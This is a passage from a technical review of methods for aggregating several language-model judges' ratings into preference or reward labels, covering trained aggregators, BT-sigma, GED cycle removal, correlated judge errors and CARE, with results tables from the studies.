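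The researchers tested two kinds of aggregator. A generalized additive model (GAM) learns a curve $g_j$ for each judge and adds up the results:

$$f(s_1, \dots, s_{10}) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} g_j(s_j)$$

A curve can capture, for example, that raising truthfulness from 1 to 2 matters more than raising it from 3 to 4. Unlike a curve, the other aggregator, a neural network with one hidden layer, can capture interactions, such as clarity mattering only when the answer is true.

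The ratings came from a language model rather than from people. The model played 14 *personas*, including a child, a professor and a CEO, and rated 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For each answer, the researchers picked one persona at random and used its rating as the target. They trained the aggregators on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

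| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

The average easily beat the best single judge, but each judge scored only one aspect of quality. A strong model with a rubric for overall quality would have been a fairer comparison, and Sprejer and colleagues list this among the baselines they did not test.

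The benefit of training is also smaller than it looks, at least for preference labels. $R^2$ falls when a method's predictions are all one point too high, but that error cancels when we compare two answers. The plain average uses a fixed scale and can't correct such errors, which may partly explain its lower $R^2$. If the ratings and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a method with an $R^2$ of 0.578 picks the higher-rated of two random answers about 77.5% of the time, compared with 76.4% for linear regression.

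The GAM relied most on the judges for truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency. The harmlessness judge was among the least important, which Sprejer and colleagues call concerning for safety. One possible reason is that few answers were harmful, so the harmlessness scores hardly varied. The same could happen with agents. If a judge checks whether the agent deleted the user's files, but such deletions are rare in the training data, the aggregator has few examples from which to learn that they matter.

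### Biased judges and biased raters

Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores so that they were too harsh, too generous or too close to the middle of the scale. The plain average lost up to 40% of its $R^2$, while the trained aggregators changed little. They attribute this to the aggregator learning, during training, how each judge uses the scale.

For preference labels, this test probably overstates the advantage of training. The distortions never changed a judge's ranking of the answers. If a judge takes one point off every score, the plain average still picks the same winner. A judge that misranks answers, perhaps because it scores long ones too high, is a more serious problem, and this test did not include one.

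In another test, the researchers replaced some of the personas with biased versions. The aggregators worked fairly well with random errors of up to three points, and $R^2$ stayed above 0.50 even when 30% of the personas made them. They did worse when personas consistently rated too high or too low, or squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. With half the personas biased in these ways, $R^2$ fell below 0.40.

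### What simulated ratings can show

The results depended heavily on whose ratings the aggregator had to predict. The GAM's $R^2$ rose to 0.695 for the average rating of all 14 personas, ranged from 0.442 (the child) to 0.693 (the student) for single personas, and was 0.625 for GPT-4's ratings, which came with the dataset.

The average is easier to predict because the aggregator's inputs don't identify which persona rated an answer. When the target comes from a random persona, the aggregator's best prediction is the personas' average rating. An answer that the child loves and the professor hates then gets a middling score, so even the best possible prediction doesn't show that they disagree.

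A more serious problem is that the judges and the personas are all language models. If they all overrate answers that sound confident, the judges' scores will predict the personas' ratings better and $R^2$ will go up, even though the labels are worse by human standards. The $R^2$ of 0.578 therefore measures how well language models predict a language model playing various people. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend checking the aggregator against a small set of human ratings, which they did not have.

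### Weighting judges with human labels

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained an aggregator on human scores for summaries, dialogues, explanations and translations. The judges are six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The aggregator uses each judge's probabilities for all the possible scores, so it can distinguish a judge that puts nearly all its probability on 4 from one that spreads it across 3, 4 and 5. It also computes new weights for every example.

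Liu and colleagues measured results with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Over ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale, the trained aggregator's correlation with human scores averaged 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge. The lead over the single judge could have been due to chance, but it persisted when the researchers added six more combinations, averaging 0.039 over all sixteen. The comparison favored the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one separately for each combination after seeing the results.

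Human labels can also provide weights for votes on pairs. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), a judge that is right on $c$ of $n$ labelled pairs gets the weight

$$w = \log \frac{c + 1}{n - c + 1}$$

This weight is close to the log-odds of the judge's accuracy, but the added 1s pull it closer to zero when there are few labels. A judge that is right on 14 of 20 pairs gets a weight of 0.76, and one that is right on 140 of 200 gets 0.84. A judge that is right on only 6 of 20 gets −0.76, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B. Spectral weights and the Dawid–Skene method can't safely reverse a judge's votes like this when most of the panel is worse than chance.

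Li found that keeping a panel's weak judges, which developers often drop, usually gives more accurate probabilities, which are what soft labels need. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, a panel of 174 reward models had a cross-entropy loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate, after both panels' probabilities were corrected using human labels. That corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 99.4% instead of 98.7%, which would make almost no difference to training. Without the correction, dropping weak judges sometimes made the panel better at picking the winner, so a developer who wants hard labels has less reason to keep them.

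A better merging rule doesn't guarantee a better trained model. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains language models with rewards based on rubrics, tested five ways of combining five small judges, including averaging and majority vote. The resulting models scored between 66.2% and 67.7%, while a model trained with a single judge scored 69.3%. The paper suggests that the judges probably used their scales differently, which made the reward less clear. However, the training judge, Qwen3-1.7B, also scored the finished models, which probably favoured the model trained with one judge.

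### BT-sigma: estimating reliability without human labels

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate how reliable judges are using only the judges' comparisons. The judges compare several texts written for the same prompt, such as sixteen summaries of one article. For each pair, judge $k$ gives a probability $p_{ij}^{(k)}$ that text $i$ is better than text $j$.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry approach gives each text a score $s_i$ and fits the scores to all the judges' probabilities at once. Qian and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging the judges' probabilities first, so every judge has the same influence. BT-sigma adds one number, $\sigma_k$, for each judge:

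$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

If text $i$'s score is 1 higher than text $j$'s, a judge with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 should give $i$ an 88% chance of being better, and a judge with a $\sigma$ of 2 should give it 62%. The model therefore treats these two probabilities as evidence of the same score difference. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ plays the same role as multiplying by the trust value in TriTrust-PBRL, but here the judges give probabilities instead of hard labels.

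BT-sigma finds the scores and the $\sigma$ values together by maximising the likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(s, \sigma) \propto \prod_k \prod_{(i,j)} P_k(i \succ j)^{\,p_{ij}^{(k)}} \big(1 - P_k(i \succ j)\big)^{1 - p_{ij}^{(k)}}$$

Before fitting, BT-sigma averages each judge's answers for the two presentation orders. If a judge gives a summary an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, BT-sigma uses 70%. The scores and $\sigma$ values start at random, and the standard optimiser L-BFGS-B adjusts them, usually for fewer than 100 steps.

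The formula also reduces an unreliable judge's influence. On each pair, judge $k$ pushes the score difference up or down in proportion to $(p_{ij}^{(k)} - P_k)/\sigma_k$. If a judge's answers don't fit any ranking well, a larger $\sigma_k$ fits them better and weakens that judge's push. Only the ratios between the $\sigma$ values matter, because doubling all of them along with all the scores leaves every probability unchanged.

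### How much did BT-sigma help?

Qian and colleagues used eight small open models to compare summaries of 100 news articles from the SummEval dataset and replies in 60 conversations from the Topical-Chat dataset. The table shows Spearman's correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four qualities per dataset.

| Method | Uses human labels | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
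| Average win probability | No | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | No | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, calibrated judges | Yes | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-sigma | No | 50.5 | 59.9 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from fitting Bradley–Terry scores, which forces the texts into one consistent ranking. The reliability parameter added only 1.1 points on summaries and 1.4 on replies. Qian and colleagues tested for statistical significance against simple averaging but not against equal-weight Bradley–Terry, so these smaller gains could be noise.

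The calibrated version uses human ratings to correct judges that are too confident or not confident enough. BT-sigma did slightly better, even though the researchers gave the calibrated version an advantage by fitting its corrections on the test data. This doesn't show that reliability estimates are better without human labels, because Li uses the labels differently, to weight judges directly by how often they are right. A direct test would apply Li's weights to the same eight judges.

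One judge, Gemma-2-9B, was about as good as the whole panel. With its comparisons fitted to a Bradley–Terry model, it scored 50.4 on summaries. On replies it scored 63.7 when the researchers used only its choice of text and ignored its probabilities. The version of BT-sigma that also ignores probabilities scored 60.2 with all eight judges but 63.5 with three of them, so weighting did not fully offset the effect of the weaker judges. Without human labels, a developer wouldn't know to choose Gemma, but a modest number of labels might be enough to find out.

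Results on a third dataset, where the judges ranked passages by relevance, also favoured BT-sigma. But Qian and colleagues left out 14 of the 21 questions because the judges' rankings barely correlated with the human ones, and a developer without human labels could not have identified those questions.

### Consistency is not accuracy

The $\sigma$ values mostly measure how much a judge contradicts itself. Across the eight judges, $1/\sigma_k$ had a correlation of at least 0.90 with a measure of self-consistency on both datasets, but only 0.72 for summaries and 0.67 for replies with how well the judge matched human ratings.

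Consistency is often a useful sign of a reliable judge, since a judge that guesses will contradict itself. But BT-sigma also gives more weight to a judge that consistently prefers longer texts, and Qian and colleagues warn that if most judges share such a bias, the final ranking may too. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that reusing one prompt template for all the judges makes a shared bias more likely.

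### Preference cycles

BT-sigma's measure of self-consistency counts *cycles*, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Even strong models often produce them. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o compared ten answers to each question, two at a time. At least one cycle appeared on 64% of the coding problems and 38% of the maths problems. Ten answers contain 120 groups of three, so even a fairly consistent judge has many chances to produce a cycle.

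A panel can produce a cycle even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three judges rank three runs in these orders:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together the majorities form a cycle. Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

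No set of rewards can satisfy all three labels. If a reward model trains on them, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A, B and C have equal rewards. If the developer collects only the first two comparisons, the reward model learns that A is best and C is worst. With only the last two, it learns that B is best. The result then depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

### GED: removing the weakest preferences

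Hu and colleagues' method, GED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise), represents each answer as a point and draws an arrow from the preferred answer in each pair to the other. It then combines the arrows from all judges. If five judges prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, the arrow from A to B has a net weight of 3. GED then removes arrows until no cycle remains, trying to keep their total weight as low as possible. Hu, Zhang and colleagues later renamed the method PGED in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026).

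Suppose three of a panel's seven judges rank the runs A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A and two rank them C-A-B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The arrow from C to A has the smallest net weight, 1, so GED removes it and ranks the runs A, B, C. It therefore labels A better than C, although four of the seven judges preferred C. Overruling that majority makes sense if the judges are making random mistakes, because it is narrow and conflicts with two wider ones.

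With the three judges in the table, each arrow has the same weight. Removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, so the final ranking depends on an arbitrary choice. Recording ties would reflect the panel's views better, but GED always produces a complete ranking.

Finding the lightest set of arrows to remove takes too long when there are many answers, so GED uses an approximation from 1993:

1. Put any answer with no incoming arrows at the front of the order, and any answer with no outgoing arrows at the back.
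2. If there are none, put at the front the answer whose outgoing weight exceeds its incoming weight by the most.
3. Repeat with the remaining answers until all of them have a place.
4. Delete every arrow that points from a later answer to an earlier one.

GED then ranks each answer by how many others it can reach by following the remaining arrows.

Hu and colleagues prove that removing the lightest set of arrows recovers the true preferences with high probability, given enough independent judges that each reverse a true preference less than half the time. The guarantee has little practical use for small panels. For ten answers in a strict order and judges that are right 70% of the time, it takes about 375 judges to guarantee a 95% probability of success under the formula. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain the results with three judges.

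### GED for choosing answers

In the main experiment, Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and three much smaller models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) compared them. The questions came from five benchmarks covering coding, maths, general instructions and assistant tasks. The table shows the average score of the chosen answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Without removing cycles | With cycles removed |
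|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.3 | – |
| Best of the three small judges alone | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Majority vote of the small judges | 53.7 | – |
| Small judges' arrows added up (GED) | 54.9 | 56.1 |

GED's panel beat the large judge by 3.0 points, but more than half of that lead disappears when the large judge's comparisons also go through cycle removal. A developer with one strong judge could therefore get much of the benefit without a panel. GED improved on a random choice much more on coding problems, where the score rose from 57.9 to 70.7, than on competition maths, where it rose from 72.8 to 75.6.

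Hu and colleagues argue that the panel is also much cheaper, at $0.09 per million input tokens compared with $0.23 for the large model. The $0.09 appears to be the price for one small judge. If so, running three judges on the same pairs would cost $0.27, slightly more than the large model.

Using better judges helped more than adding judges. Adding a fourth small model raised the average from 56.1 to 56.4, while replacing the three small models with larger ones raised it to 60.9. Weighting the small judges by how well each had chosen answers on its own gave 56.2, almost the same as equal weights. But this was a weak test of supervised weighting, because the weights ranged only from 0.32 to 0.35 in Hu and colleagues' example. A judge's score for choosing answers depends largely on how good the ten answers are, so good and bad judges get similar scores.

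### GED for choosing training data

Hu and colleagues also used GED to select training examples. Qwen1.5-14B wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the three small judges compared them. The researchers then trained two other models to imitate the answers that GED ranked first. A separate reward model scored the trained models' replies to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training answers | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
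|---|---|---|
| No further training | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| Random | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| Longest | 66.6 | 62.3 |
| ContraSolver | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| GED | 68.7 | 66.6 |

ContraSolver also resolves contradictions between comparisons, but with Qwen2-72B as the only judge. GED did clearly better for both models, encouraging evidence that a panel's choices can improve training. But Hu and colleagues did not train a model on answers chosen by a plain majority of the same three judges, so we can't tell how much removing cycles contributed. The models learned only from the best answers, not from preference labels, and no people rated the results.

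Removing cycles can discard real disagreement between judges. Hu and colleagues warn that GED favours the majority view and may treat minority preferences as noise. In the three-judge example, every judge is consistent and might have a good reason for its ranking, such as giving the most weight to price, speed or safety. The cycle then reflects the panel's actual preferences, and deleting an arrow hides it.

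### What these methods would need to label trajectories

The trained aggregator is the easiest of the three to apply to agents, because each judge scores one run at a time. It needs the same judges to score every run, and it needs target ratings for a training set. Sprejer and colleagues trained on 1,600 ratings. For agents, people should probably supply at least some of the target ratings after checking what the agent did. The training set would also need enough examples of rare but serious failures for the aggregator to learn to account for them.

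BT-sigma and GED don't need human labels, but they need several runs of the same task and judges whose comparisons overlap. If each task has only two runs, there are no cycles to remove, and GED becomes a simple vote. BT-sigma could still estimate $\sigma$ from many such pairs, but the pairs wouldn't show whether a judge's preferences form a consistent ranking.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when judges compare every pair of runs. Six runs form 15 pairs, so eight judges that see each pair in both orders make 240 comparisons per task. Ten runs and three judges require 270. Each comparison means reading two full trajectories, which may be far longer than two summaries. Hu and colleagues tested a version of GED that picks the most informative pairs, and it scored 54.9 with half the comparisons, compared with 56.1 with all of them. BT-sigma also needs the probabilities that a judge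 assigns to its possible answers, which aren't available for many commercial models. A developer could ask such a model several times and use the share of answers favoring each run, but this would require even more comparisons.

MOSAIC already compares all pairs in a group of four runs, so either method could fit into that kind of training. Neither would necessarily correct the judge's mistakes. In the example group from MOSAIC, where GPT-4o ranked the refusal of a harmless request second, the verdicts contain no cycle, so GED would remove nothing and the refusal would still come second.

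A small set of human labels could reveal such mistakes and could also be used to set weights like Li's. With 100 labelled pairs, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish the judge from one that guesses, but not from one that is right 75% of the time. The labelled pairs should come from the same kinds of tasks as the training data, because a judge that is good at comparing flight bookings may be poor at comparing code.

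## Nine language-model judges that carry about two independent votes

Spectral weights, Dawid–Skene and Dempster–Shafer fusion all assume that judges make independent errors, which is doubtful for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption by having nine models from seven companies label short texts. Their nine votes contained about as much information as two independent votes.

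### The texts and the judges

Three of Kohli's four datasets test natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two events. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item has labels from 100 people, and the most common label is the gold label.

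The fourth dataset is closer to preference labelling. It has 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the judge picks the better response in each pair. None of the four datasets contains agent trajectories, so the results may not apply to judges that read long records of actions.

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the test on the three inference datasets with 32 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

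### Counting effective votes

Suppose each of $k$ judges is wrong with probability $p$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The share of judges who are wrong on an item then has the variance

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\rho\big]$$

For $n$ independent judges, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose votes would vary as much as the panel's:

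$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the *effective number of votes*. It equals $k$ when errors are independent and 1 when every judge makes the same errors.

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The judges were wrong on about 32% of items on average, so two independent judges would both be wrong on about 11%. With this correlation, both are wrong on about 19%. Nine judges have $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes and three have $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.391) = 1.68$, so tripling the panel adds only half a vote. Adding more judges can't raise the number above $1/0.391 = 2.56$ unless the new judges are less correlated with the rest.

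The newer models did no better. All 32 together had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. For 13 judges that score chatbot answers, *RoPoLL* (2026) reports ceilings of about 2.0 votes on two datasets and 1.4 on a third. But it appears to use the correlation between the judges' scores rather than between their errors. Good judges' scores should be correlated because they all track quality, so these ceilings are probably too low.

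The effective number of votes doesn't tell us how accurate a panel is. Nine judges who toss coins have nine effective votes. Even when the individual judges are equally accurate, two panels with the same number of effective votes can perform very differently, as in this invented example:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors come from | Everyone is right on half the items and guesses on the other half | Everyone is wrong on 10% of items, and errs independently one time in six on the rest |
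| Accuracy of each judge | 75% | 75% |
| Error correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of a majority of nine | 75% | 89% |

A majority vote can correct only the errors that a minority of judges make, so it is useless in the first panel and very useful in the second.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, found a similar discrepancy in practice. Seven models judged whether programs were correct, with an average error correlation of 0.28. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. The effective number of votes hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points. All of the gain came from items on which the judges had split four to three, since changing one vote can't reverse a larger majority. (The test result had an advantage, because the full set of tests defined the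 correct answer.)

### Comparison with independent voters

To find out how much accuracy the shared errors cost, Kohli simulated a panel whose members vote independently but are otherwise like the real judges. The simulation has four steps:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and group, measure how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
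3. For each item, draw every judge's vote separately from those frequencies.
4. Take the majority vote, and repeat 10,000 times.

The real panels were 7 to 22 points less accurate than the simulated ones:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
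| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Gap from independent voting | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |

Kohli grouped the items by difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on them, to allow for errors that cluster on hard items. On MNLI, this clustering explained only 7% of the gap with three groups and 14% with ten. But human disagreement is a rough measure of how difficult an item is for language models. Items in the same group may still differ greatly in difficulty for the models, and the simulation then counts the resulting errors as part of the gap.

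The gap therefore doesn't estimate what a better panel could achieve. For the first invented panel, a simulation that ignored difficulty would predict 95% accuracy with nine judges. No panel of that kind could get above 75%, because nobody knows the answers to half the questions.

Some of the errors are also debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, but 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the gold label. Progress in AI hasn't removed these errors. The best of the 32 models that Li and colleagues tested matched the gold label on 72.0% of MNLI items, almost the same as the best of Kohli's nine. Language models may consistently read some of these sentences differently from the people who labelled them. If the labels are meant to predict human preferences, those readings are still errors,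 and a larger panel won't correct them.

All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges were independent, they would be wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split verdicts, where the majority was right on only 63% of items.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the error correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. The same might not happen with trajectories, where working through the steps could reveal a mistake that a quick reading would miss. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers and adding randomness to the models' output all left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18.

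### Why weighting the votes barely helped

Kohli also tried three alternatives to a plain majority vote. One of them, Dawid–Skene, uses only the votes. The other two use gold labels: one weights judges by their accuracy, and the other gives less weight to judges whose errors duplicate those of others. Kohli estimated these weights on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
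|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The best result from either Dawid–Skene or accuracy weights was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene closed 0.8 points of the 7.6-point gap, or about 11%.

Weighting the judges by accuracy could hardly have made a difference on MNLI, where accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. The four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the other five have 3.30, so the four can never outvote the five. Weighting can change the result only when two or more answers tie for first place, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items. Log-odds weights, which are best for independent judges, would barely change this, since the two groups would then have almost exactly equal weight.

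Dawid–Skene, like the spectral weights, overrates judges who share mistakes, but it also counts each vote as separate evidence. Suppose nine judges who are each right 67.5% of the time agree on a question with two possible answers. Dawid–Skene would give their answer a probability of 99.9%, but when Kohli's panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. Such probabilities would be far too high to use as soft labels for training. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example with three judges in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong answer, even though the calculation uses each judge's true accuracy.

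Weighting the judges by their correlations with one another addresses the overlap directly. This closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did 2.5 points worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. The method has to estimate 36 correlations from 800 items, and Kohli suspects that it fits noise.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could get a third independent vote out of this panel. The experiments don't establish this for more flexible rules, which can use the pattern of agreement among judges as evidence. In an extreme case from the paper on Ising models, each vote alone is uninformative, but the judges tend to agree on items of one class and not on items of the other. With enough judges, a rule that measures how much they agree can identify the class almost perfectly. The paper's methods also outperformed the classical ones on three real datasets with six language-model judges, so part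 of the gap may be recoverable.

### Models from different companies

Choosing models from different companies would have done little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation on MNLI was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The panel contained only two pairs from the same company, so the comparison is rough.

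A panel made up of the best model from each of the seven companies had only 1.93 effective votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for all panels of seven. This is likely because accurate models tend to fail on the same hard items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that are accurate or that share a developer or base architecture.

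Li and colleagues had more models to choose from and also found little benefit from drawing judges from different companies. They compared random panels of nine with panels that had at most one model per company. They measured a panel's diversity as the number of random human labels whose errors would vary as much as the panel's. Limiting panels to one model per company raised that number from 4.5 to 4.6 on SNLI and AlphaNLI and didn't change it on MNLI.

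Using different models is still better than prompting one model in different ways. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check claims about products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between models. With three votes per item, three models with one prompt were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

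Choosing judges by their measured errors may work better than choosing them by their makers. Li and colleagues started with the seven most accurate judges on SNLI, then replaced two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%, even though the replacements ranked 30th and 32nd out of 32 for accuracy, because the two stronger models had mostly duplicated others on the panel. However, this search needs gold labels, and the researchers measured the gain on the same items they used to choose the panel.

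### Panels of people

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators have 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. With the same correlations, nine annotators would have about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, roughly twice as many as the nine models.

The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable. Kohli drew ten of the 100 labels at random for each item, so each simulated annotator combines labels from many people and has no consistent habits. The simulated annotators' errors are correlated only because some items are harder than others. This is a reasonable model of a large crowd in which different people label each item. A fixed team with the same training and instructions might share more mistakes and have fewer effective votes.

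Human annotators' careless mistakes also raise the number of independent votes, because random errors make annotators less correlated. The human panels' higher count doesn't by itself mean that their majority labels would be more accurate.

Soft labels are better judged by how closely the split in the votes matches the split among people. Li and colleagues found that, by this measure, all 32 models together did as well as a random sample of 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They extrapolate that using 64 models would add at most about 0.1 of a person. On these datasets, asking four people per item would produce better soft labels than asking 32 models.

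### When a panel beats a single judge

The best single judge beat Kohli's panel on three of the four datasets and was practically level with it on MNLI. But a developer needs gold labels to identify the best judge, which changes from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, where it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.8 points. On MNLI, however, it scored 68.3%, nearly four points below the panel, and GPT-4o scored only 64.6%.

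This largely explains why earlier work was more optimistic. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, the panel's kappa with human verdicts was 0.76, while GPT-4's was 0.63. The panel also did better on two other question-answering datasets and on ranking chatbots, at less than a seventh of the cost.

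GPT-4 was an unusually weak judge in this test. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.73, still below the panel's. Verga and colleagues suggest that it relied too much on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. The panel beat its own best member on ranking chatbots and on two of the three question-answering datasets, though the question-answering wins were small, such as 0.763 against 0.749. These results don't fit Kohli's argument that the panel won because Verga and colleagues compared it with the average judge.

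Other studies have found panels on both sides of the line:

| Study | Panel | Best single judge | Average judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Li and colleagues, MNLI | 68.6% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Li and colleagues, SNLI | 86.5% | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Li and colleagues, AlphaNLI | 93.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 95.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |

The panel beat the average judge every time, by about two to seven points, but it did not reliably beat the best one. Two studies not in the table had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), panels without GPT-4o improved slightly as judges were added but never matched GPT-4o alone.

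SynthAVE's panel of 21 is the clearest success, even though it had only about 2.6 effective votes. Its lead over the best single judge is probably smaller than it looks, because the reference labels partly depend on the panel. Each product text came with a label from the program that generated it. When the panel's majority matched that label, the researchers accepted the label without human review, as they did for 89% of the items. An expert checked 400 of these, and the researchers' weighted estimate is that the panel was wrong on 2.4% of the whole group. Correcting for this would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge would then match the panel only if it had been right on about three quarters of those errors.

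A panel is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who has too few gold labels to tell which judge is best.

### CARE: modelling what the judges share

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from the other things that influence many judges at once, such as length or style. Their method assumes that each judge's scores reflect the true quality of an item, a few shared biases and some direct links between particular judges. It needs no gold labels. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, works as follows:

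1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry near zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split this matrix into $S - L$, where $S$ contains a few direct links between judges and $L$ contains the effects of a few hidden factors.
3. Treat the strongest factor in $L$ as quality and the rest as shared biases.
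4. Score each item by weighting the judges according to how strongly they reflect the quality factor.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles votes and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups with few direct links between them, then identifies the hidden factors from how the three groups' answers vary together.

Kohli cites a 2025 workshop paper on CARE that reported up to 25% less error, and the 2026 version reports up to 26.8%. The 26.8% figure is the reduction in the average size of scoring errors on one dataset, compared with majority vote. Compared with averaging the scores, the reduction on the same dataset was 9%.

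The results for preferences between text responses are more relevant to preference labels:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
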